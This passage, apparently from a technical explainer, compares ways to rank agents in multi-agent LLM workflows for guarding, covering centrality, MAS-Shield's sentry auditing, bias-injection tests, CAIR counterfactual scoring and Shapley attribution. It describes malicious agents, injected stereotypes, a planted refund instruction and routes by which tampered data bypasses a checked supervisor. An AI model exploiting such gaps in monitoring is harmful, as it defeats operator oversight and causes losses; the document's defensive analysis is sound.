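| Star, each leaf | 0.25 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Chain, A3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.83 | 1.00 |
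| Chain, A2 and A4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Chain, A1 and A5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The hub of the star is linked to all four other agents, lies between all six pairs of leaves, and is one step from each leaf. A leaf is one step from the hub and two steps from each of the other three leaves, which adds up to 7, so its closeness is 4/7. In the chain, A3 lies between four of the six pairs of other agents, and its distances to the other agents add up to 6.

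All the measures rank the hub of the star first, but this is weak evidence that the hub matters most. Borgatti and Everett (2006), in *A Graph-theoretic perspective on centrality*, suggest that scoring the centre of a star highest could be the test of whether something counts as a centrality measure.

In the refund service, the supervisor scores 3.0 and the other four agents tie at 0.82. The supervisor's high score is reasonable because a corrupted supervisor could mislead every other agent directly. But in the illustrative harm estimates above, the supervisor came fourth of the five, and a check on the database agent prevented about 40 times as much loss as one on the customer-facing agent. Centrality cannot separate those two agents because their positions in the graph are identical, so swapping their names would leave every score unchanged.

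The chain has a different problem. Its links are two-way, so the agents at both ends get the same score. Suppose the chain is a document pipeline in which A5 writes the answer. No later agent can correct A5's mistakes, but A5 scores 0.65, the same as A1 and barely a third of A3's score.

Making the links one-way helps only partly, and the ranking depends on an easily overlooked setting, the direction in which distances are measured. NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, calculates *closeness centrality* using distances from the other nodes to the one being scored. For a one-way chain, this inward measure gives A1 to A5 scores of 0, 0.25, 0.33, 0.38 and 0.40, which puts the last agent first. Reversing the graph, as the documentation suggests for outward distances, puts A1 first. Inward closeness measures how easily other agents' content can reach an agent, and outward closeness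 measures how easily its own content can reach others. Even with inward closeness in the sum, A3 comes first and A5 fourth, because degree and betweenness are both higher for agents in the middle. Eigenvector centrality fails because, without loops, the only eigenvalue is λ = 0.

Centrality measures also rest on assumptions about what travels over the links. *Centrality and network flow* (Borgatti, 2005) classifies network traffic by the routes it takes and how it spreads, and matches measures to each type. Betweenness suits traffic such as parcels, which take the shortest route and are in only one place at a time. But a false delivery date spreads by copying. The database agent still has it after sending it to the supervisor, which may repeat it to several agents or send it back for confirmation. Betweenness also gives every pair of agents equal weight, although the customer-facing agent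 and the policy agent may have little to tell each other.

### How MAS-Shield uses the scores

*MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence based on this kind of ranking. It scores each agent's importance using the sum in the table above, which weights degree, betweenness and closeness equally. The system treats the top 30% of agents as critical and checks their outputs first.

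Each check begins with three sentries, small models that the system draws at random from a pool of auditors. Each sentry reads the output and votes to pass or escalate it, without working out its own answer or writing an assessment. If all three vote to pass, the output goes through. Otherwise, it goes to a panel of larger models, which decides by majority.

If the critical agent's output is clean, the system skips the agents upstream of it and moves to the next critical agent. If the output is bad, the system traces back along the incoming messages and checks the agents that contributed, until it reaches the previous critical agent or the original request. The pseudocode differs from this written description in that it marks the agents downstream for another check. An operator would want to check upstream to find the source of the fault and downstream to find agents that have already used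 the bad output.

Requiring unanimity makes it hard for corrupt auditors to let an attack through. If f of the n auditors are corrupt and the system draws m sentries, the chance that every sentry is corrupt is about (f/n)ᵐ. With 30% of auditors corrupt and four sentries, that is 0.8%. This calculation doesn't cover mistakes by honest auditors. In the main tests, all three sentries ran on the same model, Qwen-3-14B, so a fault that fooled one might fool the others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that sophisticated attacks could exploit such shared blind spots.

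The rule also produces many false alarms, because any one sentry can raise an alarm. With no attack under way, the sentries alone wrongly flagged 10.9% to 12.7% of outputs, depending on how the agents were arranged. If the sentries' errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of only about 4% per sentry would produce this. Adding the panel cut the overall rate to between 1.9% and 3.1%.

### What the tests of MAS-Shield measured

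The main tests used six worker agents, one of them malicious, and six auditors. Wang and colleagues arranged the workers as a chain, a cycle, a star, a tree and a complete graph, in which every agent is linked to every other. The workers ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and answered questions on common sense, school mathematics, exam subjects and simple facts. The malicious worker tried to spread wrong answers with methods such as plausible but false arguments, prejudiced rants and attempts to divert the other agents from their roles.

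On average, the attacks lowered accuracy by 21.4 percentage points, and MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of them. The reported recovery rate of 92.5% is therefore the share of lost accuracy that the defence restored, not the share of attacks it caught. On the common-sense questions in the star, for example, accuracy fell from 91.75% to 68.73% under attack and rose to 90.78% with the defence.

MAS-Shield also added less delay than majority voting, the method Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Without an attack, MAS-Shield added 13.9% to the running time and majority voting added 48.0%, so MAS-Shield's added delay was 71% smaller. During attacks, the figures were 25.6% and 46.7%, and the reduction fell to 45%, probably because of more escalations and tracing back.

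The recovery rate and the time saved both depend on the sentries and the panel as well as the ranking. To isolate the ranking's contribution, a separate test compared checking the agents it selected with checking randomly chosen agents and checking all agents.

| Arrangement | Gain in accuracy over random selection |
|---|---|
| Star | 5.1 points |
| Chain | 2.9 points |
| Tree | 2.9 points |
| Cycle | About 0 |
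| Complete graph | About 0 |

This pattern makes sense because every agent in a cycle or a complete graph has the same score, so choosing the top 30% is no better than choosing at random. In a star of six agents, by contrast, two random picks miss the hub two times out of three. Ranking by position brought accuracy close to that of checking every agent. But even the 5.1-point gain is small compared with the roughly 20 points that the whole system restored, which suggests that most of the recovery came from the auditing rather than the choice of agents.

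A comparison with Aegean, a method that relies on consensus among agents, supports the same conclusion. On common-sense questions, with one in six auditors corrupted at random, MAS-Shield and Aegean scored within about a point of each other in every arrangement. On school mathematics in the star arrangement, where ranking by position should help most, Aegean scored 73.6% and MAS-Shield 70.3%. The main reason to rank by position is therefore to reduce the resources spent on checking.

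Two features of the tests limit what they imply for a refund service. Every worker answered the same question, so a sentry could often detect a wrong answer from general knowledge, which doesn't include when a particular pair of headphones arrived. Also, the argument for checking only a small share of agents assumes a network in which a few hubs have most of the links, as in many large networks. In such a network, a long path is very likely to cross a critical agent. Five or six agents are too few to form one, and a cycle has no hubs.

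### When a clean result does not clear the agents upstream

MAS-Shield saves time by skipping the agents upstream of a critical agent whose output is clean. This relies on the assumption that everything that led to a clean output is also clean, which fails when information bypasses the critical agent.

Suppose a developer speeds up the refund service by adding a channel that sends the price straight from the database agent to the transaction agent. The database agent still reports the delivery date to the supervisor. A customer returns $180 headphones within the 30 days, and an attacker changes the price on the new channel to $1,800. The supervisor correctly approves the refund and tells the transaction agent to pay the price on record. The sentries check the supervisor's message and pass it. The system then skips checking the database agent, and the transaction agent pays out $1,800.

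The new channel hardly changes the ranking. It lowers the supervisor's score from 3.0 to 2.83 and raises the scores of the database and transaction agents from 0.82 to 1.17. Thirty per cent of five agents is 1.5, so an operator who rounds down would check only the supervisor, while one who rounds up would also have to choose between the database and transaction agents, which are tied.

One can find such routes by removing the critical agent from the directed communication graph and checking whether the upstream agent can still reach the agent whose action would cause the harm. If it can, a clean result at the critical agent does not rule out harm from the upstream agent. With the new channel, the database agent can still reach the transaction agent after the supervisor is removed. In the original service it cannot, because every message goes through the supervisor.

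Passing this test is still not enough. The false delivery date does go through the supervisor, and most checks there would miss it. A clean result means only that the check found nothing. If p is the chance of a fault, c the chance that the check catches it and f the false-alarm rate, the chance that a fault remains after a clean result is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With illustrative values of 1% for p and 2% for f, a check that catches 70% of false dates lowers the risk from 1% to 0.3%. A check that catches only 5% leaves it at 0.97%. Skipping the database agent might be reasonable after the first check, but the second gives the operator almost no new information.

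### Inject the same bias at different positions

MAS-Shield's tests compared ways of choosing which agents to check. A more direct test of centrality is to put bad content into one agent at a time and see how much changes. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, November 2026) did this with groups of five agents.

Chataigner and colleagues gave all the agents in a group the same model and the same yes-or-no question about a person: whether they earn more than $50,000, will reoffend within two years, or will return to hospital within 30 days. They replaced the responses of one or more agents with "yes" for men and "no" for women, justified by a crude stereotype, and counted how many later decisions differed from a run without the replacement. They tested five models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 1,000 records for each question, with the agents connected in a star, a chain,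 a cycle, a fully connected group, or a mesh in which each agent heard from three others.

The results for the star network support ranking agents by centrality. With Qwen3-8B, replacing the hub's first answer changed about 27% of the leaves' decisions and 22% of the hub's own later decisions. Replacing the answers of one, two or three leaves changed almost none of the hub's final decisions, and replacing all four changed about 13.5%. But the hub also spoke first and made the final decision, so the order in which agents spoke may explain part of the effect.

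The chain separates the two explanations, and centrality does poorly there. The share of later decisions that changed generally rose as the replacement moved towards the end. With the larger Gemma model, it was 17% when the researchers replaced A1's answer and 30% when they replaced A4's. Centrality ranks A3 above A4 and gives A2 and A4 the same score. Some of the increase comes from how the researchers calculated the average. The figure for A1 includes all four later agents, even distant ones where the effect has faded, while the figure for A4 includes only A5. For an operator who cares about the final decision, though, late faults are more dangerous because the effects of early ones fade along the chain.

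A fault next to the final decision can have less effect than one further away. In the cycle, A5 passes its answer back to A1, which makes the final decision. With Qwen3-8B, replacing A5's answer changed about 14% of those decisions, while replacing A4's changed 28%. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that A1 may detect and reject a blatant stereotype that comes directly from A5, but miss one that A4 wrote and A5 paraphrased. The effect of a fault varied by a factor of two even though all five agents in a two-way cycle have identical centrality scores.

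In the fully connected and mesh groups, replacing up to three of the five agents had little effect. Even with four replaced, only about 12% of Qwen3-8B's later decisions changed in the fully connected groups and about 10% in the mesh groups. Like the ablation of MAS-Shield, this suggests that choosing agents by position gains little when each agent receives messages from nearly all the others.

The results also depended on the model. Qwen3-8B tended to adopt the bias. The larger Gemma model changed many decisions in the chain but moved away from the bias, so its high influence did not mean that the injected stereotype had succeeded. Some Qwen models changed many answers between runs even without interference, so small differences between their positions are hard to interpret.

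The finding that late faults do more damage may not hold in a workflow that divides information among its agents. Suppose that each later agent in a chain passes on a share s of the errors it receives. A fault at A1 then affects the final answer with probability s⁴, and a fault at A4 with probability s. If s is 0.5, these probabilities are about 6% and 50%. If s is 1, both are 100%, and an early fault is as dangerous as a late one. Chataigner and colleagues gave every agent the full record, so each had a chance to correct the one before it. In the refund service, no later agent can correct a false delivery date, so s is close to 1 for that fault. It would be lower for a misread policy if the supervisor knew the rules. The graph has the same links in both cases, so an operator has to measure s by changing an agent's output and observing how later agents respond.

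## Score agents by changing their outputs

CAIR ranks agents by changing their outputs one at a time and rerunning the rest of the workflow. Giloni and colleagues split the method into a slow offline analysis, done before the service handles requests, and a quick online lookup for each new request.

### How CAIR scores one request

The offline analysis starts with representative queries, one sample request for each function of the workflow. The refund service might have one each for refunds, delivery questions and complaints. An operator can write them by hand, generate them from a description of the system, or group past requests by similarity and take one from each group.

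For each query, the analysis has five steps:

1. Run the workflow normally and record the input and output of every activation.
2. Choose one activation and have a language model write a counterfactual output, which should differ from the original as much as possible but still be a plausible response to the same input.
3. Put the counterfactual in place of the original and run all the later activations again.
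4. Measure how much the final output, the agent's own output and the order of activations changed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other activation.

CAIR compares texts with SBERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a vector, or list of numbers. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 0 for identical texts and close to 1 for unrelated ones. The final output change (FOC) is the distance between the original final output and the new one. The agent output change (AOC) is the distance between the agent's original output and its counterfactual. CAIR combines them into the output change (OC):

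OC = FOC − AF × AOC

The amplification factor (AF) is the share of a run's activations that remain, counting the current one. For activation j of J, it is (J − j + 1) / J.

The workflow change (WC) is the edit distance between the old and new activation orders. It counts how many agents one would have to add, remove or substitute to turn one order into the other. The influence score is

α × OC + β × WC

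Giloni and colleagues set α to 0.6 and β to 0.4, and advise raising β when agents have more freedom to choose which agent acts next. If an agent runs several times, CAIR keeps its highest score, because averaging could hide strong influence at one point.

The replacement message has to be plausible because later agents may react to a strange message in ways they never would to an ordinary mistake. The extreme case is an empty message. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) shows that if a later agent reads a message verbatim, replacing it with an empty one shifts the distribution of what that agent sees by at least 1 − p, where p is the probability that the sender would have sent an empty message anyway. If a database agent always reports something, p is 0, and an empty message would put the supervisor in a situation that never occurs in normal use.

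A plausible counterfactual may not test the fault an operator cares about. CAIR prompts the model to change the original output as much as possible while preserving its main elements. If the model treats the delivery date as a main element and changes everything else in the database agent's report, the test won't show how a false date affects the workflow. An operator worried about false dates should ask for one in the prompt.

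A counterfactual that changes a fact should also change the explanation that goes with it. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (Hsu, Ku and Chen, 2026) tested chains of three agents, each of which judged whether a Taiwanese official should be recalled, on a scale from −1 to +1. The first agent saw ten real social media comments, most of which favoured recall. Later agents' judgments moved by 0.097 on average when they received the previous agent's judgment and reasons, by 0.067 when they received only the reasons, and by 0.021 when they received only the numerical judgment and a confidence rating. A counterfactual that changes a number but keeps the old reasoning may therefore understate an agent's influence.

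### Why late agents tend to rank higher

The table uses illustrative numbers to show the effect of the amplification factor in a run with four activations. Every counterfactual differs from the original by the same amount (AOC = 0.6) and changes the final output by the same amount (FOC = 0.5).

| Activation | AF | AF × AOC | OC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
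| Third | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The four agents have the same effect on the final output, but they rank in the order they ran. The amplification factor causes the whole difference in ranking.

The last agent often has a further advantage. In many workflows its output is the final output, so its FOC equals its AOC and its OC is AOC × (1 − 1/J). With four activations and an AOC of 0.6, its OC is 0.45. With the same AOC, the third agent would need an FOC of 0.75 to match that score, the second 0.90 and the first 1.05. Two texts on the same subject rarely have a distance above 1, so the first agent has almost no chance of ranking first.

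An early change affects more of the workflow, and Giloni and colleagues include the factor to remove that effect from the score. But an early agent influences the final output by affecting the agents after it, so removing this effect also removes some of the influence that CAIR is meant to measure.

Early changes may not have the advantage the factor is meant to cancel. In the chains that Hsu and colleagues tested, the comments moved the first agent's judgment by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so more than half of the effect disappeared in two handoffs. This fading already lowers an early agent's FOC, and the factor lowers its score again. If an error does not fade, as with the false delivery date, an early error and a late one should score the same, but the factor still ranks the late one higher.

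Subtraction also makes the score depend on how much the counterfactual differs from the original output. If later agents ignore an agent completely, its FOC is 0 and its OC is −AF × AOC, so the score falls as that difference grows. In the four-activation example, an ignored agent would score −0.15 in the last position and −0.60 in the first.

Dividing FOC by AOC would avoid both problems. All four agents in the table would score 0.83, and an ignored agent would score 0 wherever it ran. *IF-MAP* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses division in a related method for choosing which agent to improve. It changes an agent's prompt in up to ten ways and measures how much the workflow's error rate changes each time. It divides each change in error rate by the distance between the old and new prompts, then fits a linear model to estimate how strongly the workflow responds to that agent.

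Mao and colleagues compared their method with averaging the size of the changes in error. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated. For predicting which agents would benefit most from a stronger model, their method scored 0.778 and the average scored 0.663. For predicting which would benefit most from a better prompt, the average scored slightly higher, at 0.774 to 0.741. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of division, because the linear model also uses the direction of each change. Dividing by a tiny change also exaggerates random variation, so Mao and colleagues discard changes with a distance near zero.

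### When a change alters the order of agents

Workflow change (WC) can detect harm that text distance understates. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on headphones that arrived 47 days ago, and the run has seven activations and ends in a refusal. In one counterfactual, the database agent reports that the headphones arrived 12 days ago, so the supervisor approves the refund, and the transaction agent pays it and reports back. This adds one activation each of the transaction agent and the supervisor, so WC is 2. A second counterfactual only replaces the customer-facing agent's warm refusal with a curt one, which leaves the order of activations unchanged.

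The distances in the table are illustrative.

| | Database agent gives a false date | Customer-facing agent rewords the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| AF | 5/7 | 1/7 |
| AOC | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| FOC | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| OC | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| WC | 2 | 0 |
| Score with WC as a count | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Score with WC divided by 9 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The reworded refusal has a higher OC than the false date, even though the false date costs the shop $180 and the rewording costs it nothing. Adding the workflow change (WC) puts the database agent first, but dividing WC by 9, the length of the longer run, reverses the ranking again.

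The published formula uses the count without dividing it, so each added, removed or substituted agent adds 0.4 to the score. In the four-activation example, the gap in OC between the first and last agents contributes only 0.27. An operator who wants to reuse the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 should check whether the code that Giloni and colleagues released rescales the edit distance.

The workflow change does not capture harm that leaves the order of activations unchanged. For example, if the database agent gives the price of an eligible return as $1,800 instead of $180, the same nine activations follow. With an AOC of 0.05 and an FOC of 0.02, the agent's score is about −0.01. The database agent can therefore score very high or very low, depending on which fault the counterfactual contains.

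Routers and orchestrators get a high workflow change (WC) partly because of CAIR's prompts, which tell the model to name a different branch for a router, and to name a different agent or end the run for an orchestrator. This is a reasonable way to test agents that choose who acts next, but it makes their high rankings less informative. In a sequential workflow the order is fixed, so WC is always 0 and the ranking depends only on OC.

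### Allow for chance

A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the final output may change even if changing an agent's output has no effect. Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, does not fully prevent this. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that an agent running on Qwen3-32B, also at temperature 0, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of tasks across ten identical evaluations.

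Chance affects early activations most because testing them reruns more of the workflow. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) points out that an irrelevant early step can look influential only because the test also reruns the later step that decides the outcome.

This is a better reason to correct for position than the one behind the amplification factor, but AF × AOC is the wrong correction. The later steps would vary randomly even if the agent's output were unchanged. An operator can measure that variation with control runs, which restart from the same point with the original output in place. Subtracting the control runs' average FOC from the counterfactual runs' average leaves the effect of the change. For example, two agents might both have an average FOC of 0.30. If the control runs average 0.25 for the early agent and 0.05 for the late one, their corrected scores are 0.05 and 0.25.

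Shah handles chance differently, in a tool that finds which step caused a particular failure. The tool draws a new output for one step from the same model, runs the remaining steps many times, and estimates how often the result is bad, with a confidence interval. It then selects the latest step at which a new draw still makes a clear difference, because after that the outcome is settled. In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to issue a refund, and the tool identifies the decision to refund as the cause, rather than the payment call or the confirmation message. Shah tested the method on small synthetic models with known causes, including one in which the middle of three steps decided the outcome. The tool explains individual failures but does not rank agents across many requests.

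Keeping an agent's highest score also favors agents that run more often, because they have more chances to get a high score by luck. Suppose the random error in each score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. Taking the highest of the supervisor's four scores would raise its result by about 0.10 on average. The customer-facing agent, with two activations, would gain about 0.06, and an agent that ran once would gain nothing. Averaging several repeats of each test before taking the maximum reduces this bias.

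CAIR uses one counterfactual for each activation, which may be too few. When Mao and colleagues tried three prompt changes per agent, their ranking's agreement with the observed gains from better prompts was only 0.289, compared with 0.415 for five changes and 0.741 for up to ten. CAIR may need fewer because it does not fit a model to the results. Giloni and colleagues did find that ranking quality stayed about the same as they added representative queries, but they tested this on only one of the 230 functions in their dataset, from a gift-recommendation workflow.

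### Look up the ranking when a request arrives

CAIR stores a vector for each representative query, along with the agent scores and ranking for that query. When a new request arrives, CAIR computes the request's vector, finds the most similar stored query, and uses that query's ranking. This takes almost no time compared with a call to a language model. If a developer adds a function to the workflow, the operator can analyse a query for that function without repeating the analysis of the other queries.

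Giloni and colleagues tested the lookup on a gift-suggestion workflow with ten requests, one for each function, and it matched all ten correctly. The test was small, and each function had its own kind of request.

The refund service is harder because two customers can send the same message and need different agents. The delivery date decides between a payment and a refusal, but it is in the database rather than the message, so the lookup cannot distinguish the two cases. If the stored query ended in a refusal, the transaction agent would not have run and would have no score. The operator could analyse an approved and a refused request, store the results together, and give each agent its highest score.

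The lookup also returns the nearest stored query even when that query isn't similar to the request. An operator could set a minimum similarity and check every agent when a request falls below it. This would make unusual requests slower, but the service would not rely on a ranking made for an unrelated task.

### How much the analysis costs

After CAIR replaces the output of activation j, it has to rerun the J − j activations that follow. If the reruns are about as long as the original run, testing every activation takes

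(J − 1) + (J − 2) + … + 0 = J(J − 1)/2

activations. Writing the counterfactuals takes another J model calls, bringing the total to J(J + 1)/2 steps for each representative query.

Giloni and colleagues' longest analysis took 1,466 seconds, for a story-writing workflow with 13 activations. The formula gives 91 steps for this workflow, so each step took about 16 seconds. From this they estimated that analyzing a system with 70 activations per request and 15 representative queries would take about a week.

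The formula leaves out the first, unchanged run, which adds J activations. Including it raises the story workflow's total to 104 steps and lowers the time per step to about 14 seconds. The estimate for the large system is then a little over six days, so the omission makes little difference. The quadratic growth matters much more, because doubling the length of a run roughly quadruples the analysis time. The reruns are independent, so an operator can save time by running them in parallel, but the number of model calls stays the same.

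An approved refund has nine activations, so its analysis takes 54 steps including the first run. At an illustrative 3 seconds per step, that is less than three minutes. Repeating the tests and adding control runs costs more. With R counterfactual runs and R control runs for each activation, the total is

J + RJ²

With five of each, the refund needs 414 steps, or about 21 minutes. Even a careful analysis is therefore affordable for a small workflow.

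The operator has to disconnect any tool that has real effects before starting the reruns. In an approved refund, the transaction agent is the seventh activation, so replacing any of the first six outputs could run it again. With a live payment function, replacing each of the nine outputs once could refund the customer six more times. Shah used mock tools for this reason, and the refund service would need a mock payment function that records each call without moving money.

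Zhang and colleagues avoid reruns in AgentSoV by estimating influence from the equations they fit to a workflow's stages. They set the information entering at stage k to zero, keep the inputs to the other stages fixed, and calculate the change in the final measurement:

Cₙ Fₙ Fₙ₋₁ … Fₖ₊₁ Bₖ uₖ

Here uₖ is the information entering at stage k, Bₖ determines how it enters the state, the F matrices carry it through the later stages, and Cₙ converts the final state into a measurement. The length of the resulting vector is the stage's influence. The calculation is quick once the matrices are known, but it is only as accurate as the linear model. Because it keeps the other inputs fixed, it suits a regular sequence of stages better than an orchestrator that might call a different agent after a change.

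### How well the rankings match a reference

Nobody knows the true order of influence in these workflows, so Giloni and colleagues tested CAIR against a reference ranking from another method, which they call classical feature importance (CFI). For each function, they ran the workflow on 150 requests and recorded what each agent received and produced. They represented each agent by the difference between its input and output, and trained a statistical model to predict the final output's vector from these differences. They then used SHAP, a standard tool for explaining predictions, to estimate how much each agent contributed.

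They compared CAIR with the reference ranking on AAW-Zoo, a dataset of 30 workflows they generated with OpenAI's o1 model. It has ten sequential, ten orchestrator and ten router workflows. Each sequential or orchestrator workflow has ten functions and each router workflow has three, for a total of 230. The reference ranking therefore required 34,500 runs, while CAIR needed only one representative query per function.

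The table shows how often CAIR and eigenvector centrality agreed with the reference. Eigenvector centrality scores an agent by how well connected its neighbours are. The top two agents count as a match in either order.

| Arrangement | Method | Same top agent | Same top two | Same exact order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | CAIR | 35.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Sequential | Eigenvector | 48.0% | 57.0% | 26.0% |
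| Orchestrator | CAIR | 100% | 65.5% | 23.8% |
| Orchestrator | Eigenvector | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Router | CAIR | 93.3% | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Router | Eigenvector | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | CAIR | 76.1% | 81.0% | 29.3% |
| Overall | Eigenvector | 49.3% | 19.0% | 8.7% |

A random ranking would match the reference's top agent 15.9% of the time and its exact order 0.3% of the time, so CAIR clearly agrees with the reference more often than chance. But it gives a different full order in seven cases out of ten. The overall figures weight the three arrangements equally, although routers have only 30 of the 230 functions. Weighting by function lowers top-agent agreement from 76.1% to about 71%.

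CAIR's biggest advantage is in router workflows, where the important agents depend on which branch handles the request, but centrality gives the same ranking for every request. In orchestrator workflows, both methods always match the reference's top-ranked agent. For CAIR, this is partly because the prompts make the orchestrator change the order of agents. CAIR is more useful for telling the remaining agents apart, since centrality gives them all the same score.

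In sequential workflows, eigenvector centrality was better than CAIR at identifying the top agent and slightly better at matching the exact order. CAIR's top two agents matched the reference in 84% of cases, but its first agent matched in only 35%, so it often found the right pair and reversed them. Giloni and colleagues report that all the methods ranked later agents higher in these chains, which they attribute to a real effect of position. But the amplification factor would produce the same pattern even if every agent had equal influence. They did not compare CAIR with ranking agents by how late they run, so it is hard to know how much CAIR's reruns add in a fixed chain.

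The reference can also favour late agents for reasons other than influence. The last agent's output is often the final output, so its features predict the final output well. And because CFI learns from correlations, it can score an agent as influential even if later agents ignore its output. In a gift-suggestion workflow, for example, an agent that reports the recipient's hobbies will tend to produce text related to the final suggestions, even if the next agent takes the hobbies directly from the customer's request. CAIR's tests are closer to showing cause and effect, so some of its disagreements with the reference may be errors in the reference.

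This also weakens the evidence for the details of CAIR's formula. The full formula agreed with CFI better than versions with parts left out, and weights near 0.6 and 0.4 gave similar results. But a correction that favours late agents will improve agreement with any reference that also favours them.

Giloni and colleagues asked two researchers from their team, neither of whom had helped develop CAIR or the dataset, to judge the cases where the two rankings differed. The researchers read descriptions of the functions and agents and chose the ranking they agreed with more. They preferred CAIR in 58% of cases overall, with 61% for sequential workflows, 66% for orchestrators and 48% for routers. The router result covers only about 18 functions, too few to show a preference either way. The researchers also judged which agents seemed important without observing what happened when an agent failed.

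The researchers also tried CAIR on the eight-agent LangGraph example, which has a research team and a writing team. They used one request that needed both teams, one for research only and one for writing only. They expected the orchestrators to rank highest, followed by the agents on the relevant team, and CAIR's rankings fitted this pattern. Centrality gave the same ranking for all three requests. The expected pattern did not specify an order within each team. On the writing-only request, CAIR ranked the agent that drafts the document last of five, behind the note taker and the chart generator, which might surprise an operator who wants to guard the document's text.

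### Measure loss instead of text distance

The AAW-Zoo workflows perform tasks such as suggesting gifts, writing recipes and planning trips. Their agents can search the web, summarise Wikipedia and generate images, but cannot make payments or delete records, so the final output is most of what the user gets. A large change in its text therefore usually means a large change in the result. In the refund service, however, a wrongful payment may not show in the reply.

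Other automatic scores for workflows have a similar weakness. *WorkflowPerturb* (Kanda, Las-Casas and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 44,757 workflow plans damaged by removing steps, merging them or changing their descriptions. According to the paper, scores for such plans are often poorly calibrated, so a change in score does not directly show how serious the damage is. Likewise, an FOC of 0.4 is not necessarily twice as bad as an FOC of 0.2.

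An operator can keep CAIR's counterfactual runs but replace FOC with the loss each run causes. Shah's tool works this way, scoring each run from 0 to 1 with a function the user supplies. If the refund service scored runs by the amount refunded against policy, the false delivery date would score $180, the inflated price $1,620 and the reworded refusal $0, with no correction for text distance.

Averaging these losses over many realistic faults estimates h, the average loss if an agent's bad output gets through. The counterfactuals have to resemble the faults that occur in practice, in roughly the same proportions. They don't measure how often the agent fails or how often the guardrail would catch a failure, so the operator still needs audits and detector tests.

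Loss also provides a better test of the ranking than agreement with another model. Mao and colleagues ranked agents in six workflows for writing code, answering questions and solving mathematics problems, then gave each agent a stronger model in turn and measured the improvement. Upgrading the top-ranked agent improved performance 1.86 to 2.05 times as much as upgrading a random agent, depending on the new model. The equivalent test for guardrails is to guard each agent in turn, inject the same set of faults, and compare the losses prevented. The two tests could produce different results, because the agent that benefits most from a stronger model may not be the one whose errors a guardrail can catch.

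## Score agents by removing or replacing them

CAIR changes one output at a time, not the agents themselves. An operator can instead change an agent, for example by removing it or running it on a different model, and measure the effect on the workflow's performance over many tasks. Different ways of doing this produce different rankings, and Lu and colleagues use a framework to explain why.

### The choices behind a score

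In Lu and colleagues' framework, an agent's score depends on the behaviour measured, the intervention applied to the agent, and the groups of agents compared. The behaviour can be anything expressed as a number, such as task success, running cost or money lost. In the medical audit, changing only the behaviour measured reversed the rankings.

Let ν(S) be the workflow's average result when the operator applies the intervention to every agent in the set S and leaves the others alone. The score of agent i is

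φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(S) × [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)]

The sum covers every set S of agents that does not contain i. Each bracket is the effect of changing agent i after changing the agents in S, and the weight wᵢ(S) sets how much that case counts. If the measure is task success, a negative removal score means the workflow does worse without the agent.

The leave-one-out score puts all the weight on the empty set, so it compares the original workflow with one in which only agent i has changed:

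φᵢ = ν({i}) − ν(∅)

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, uses every set. With n agents it is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [ν(S ∪ {i}) − ν(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

where |S| is the number of agents in S and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. One can also think of it as changing the agents one by one in a random order, noting the effect when agent i's turn comes, and averaging over all orders. The agents' Shapley values always add up to the effect of changing all of them.

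### When two agents do the same job

Suppose a smaller refund service has two identical database agents, A and B, and a decision agent, C, which acts on whichever report arrives first. The service works if C and at least one database agent are present. Let ν be 1 when it works and 0 otherwise. The table shows the effect of removing A in each case.

| Agents already removed | Effect of removing A | Shapley weight |
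|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/3 |
| B | −1 | 1/6 |
| C | 0 | 1/6 |
| B and C | 0 | 1/3 |

The leave-one-out score uses only the first row, so it is 0 for A and, by symmetry, for B. It is −1 for C. The Shapley values are −1/6 each for A and B, and −2/3 for C. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) also points out that leave-one-out fails when agents are redundant.

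An operator who read the zeros as "no check needed" could lose money. If the stored delivery date is false, both database agents report it, and blocking A's report doesn't help because C uses B's. The service needs a check on both reports or one check at C, where the reports arrive. The Shapley values at least show that the database agents matter as a pair, and they rank C first. But they rank C first because nothing works without it, not because it is a good place to catch a false date.

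The zeros are informative if the two database agents make mistakes independently. When A misreads a record, a check can block its report and C can continue with B's correct report. A false alarm on A also does little harm, because C can still use B's report.

### Four ways to change an agent

Lu and colleagues compared four interventions. Removal takes the agent out of the workflow. Imagined removal leaves the workflow unchanged and asks a language model whether the task would still have succeeded without the agent. Model replacement keeps the agent's role, prompt and tools but runs it on a different model. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) had earlier scored the modules inside an agent, such as planning and reflection, in this way. Prompt optimisation keeps the model and rewrites the agent's instructions.

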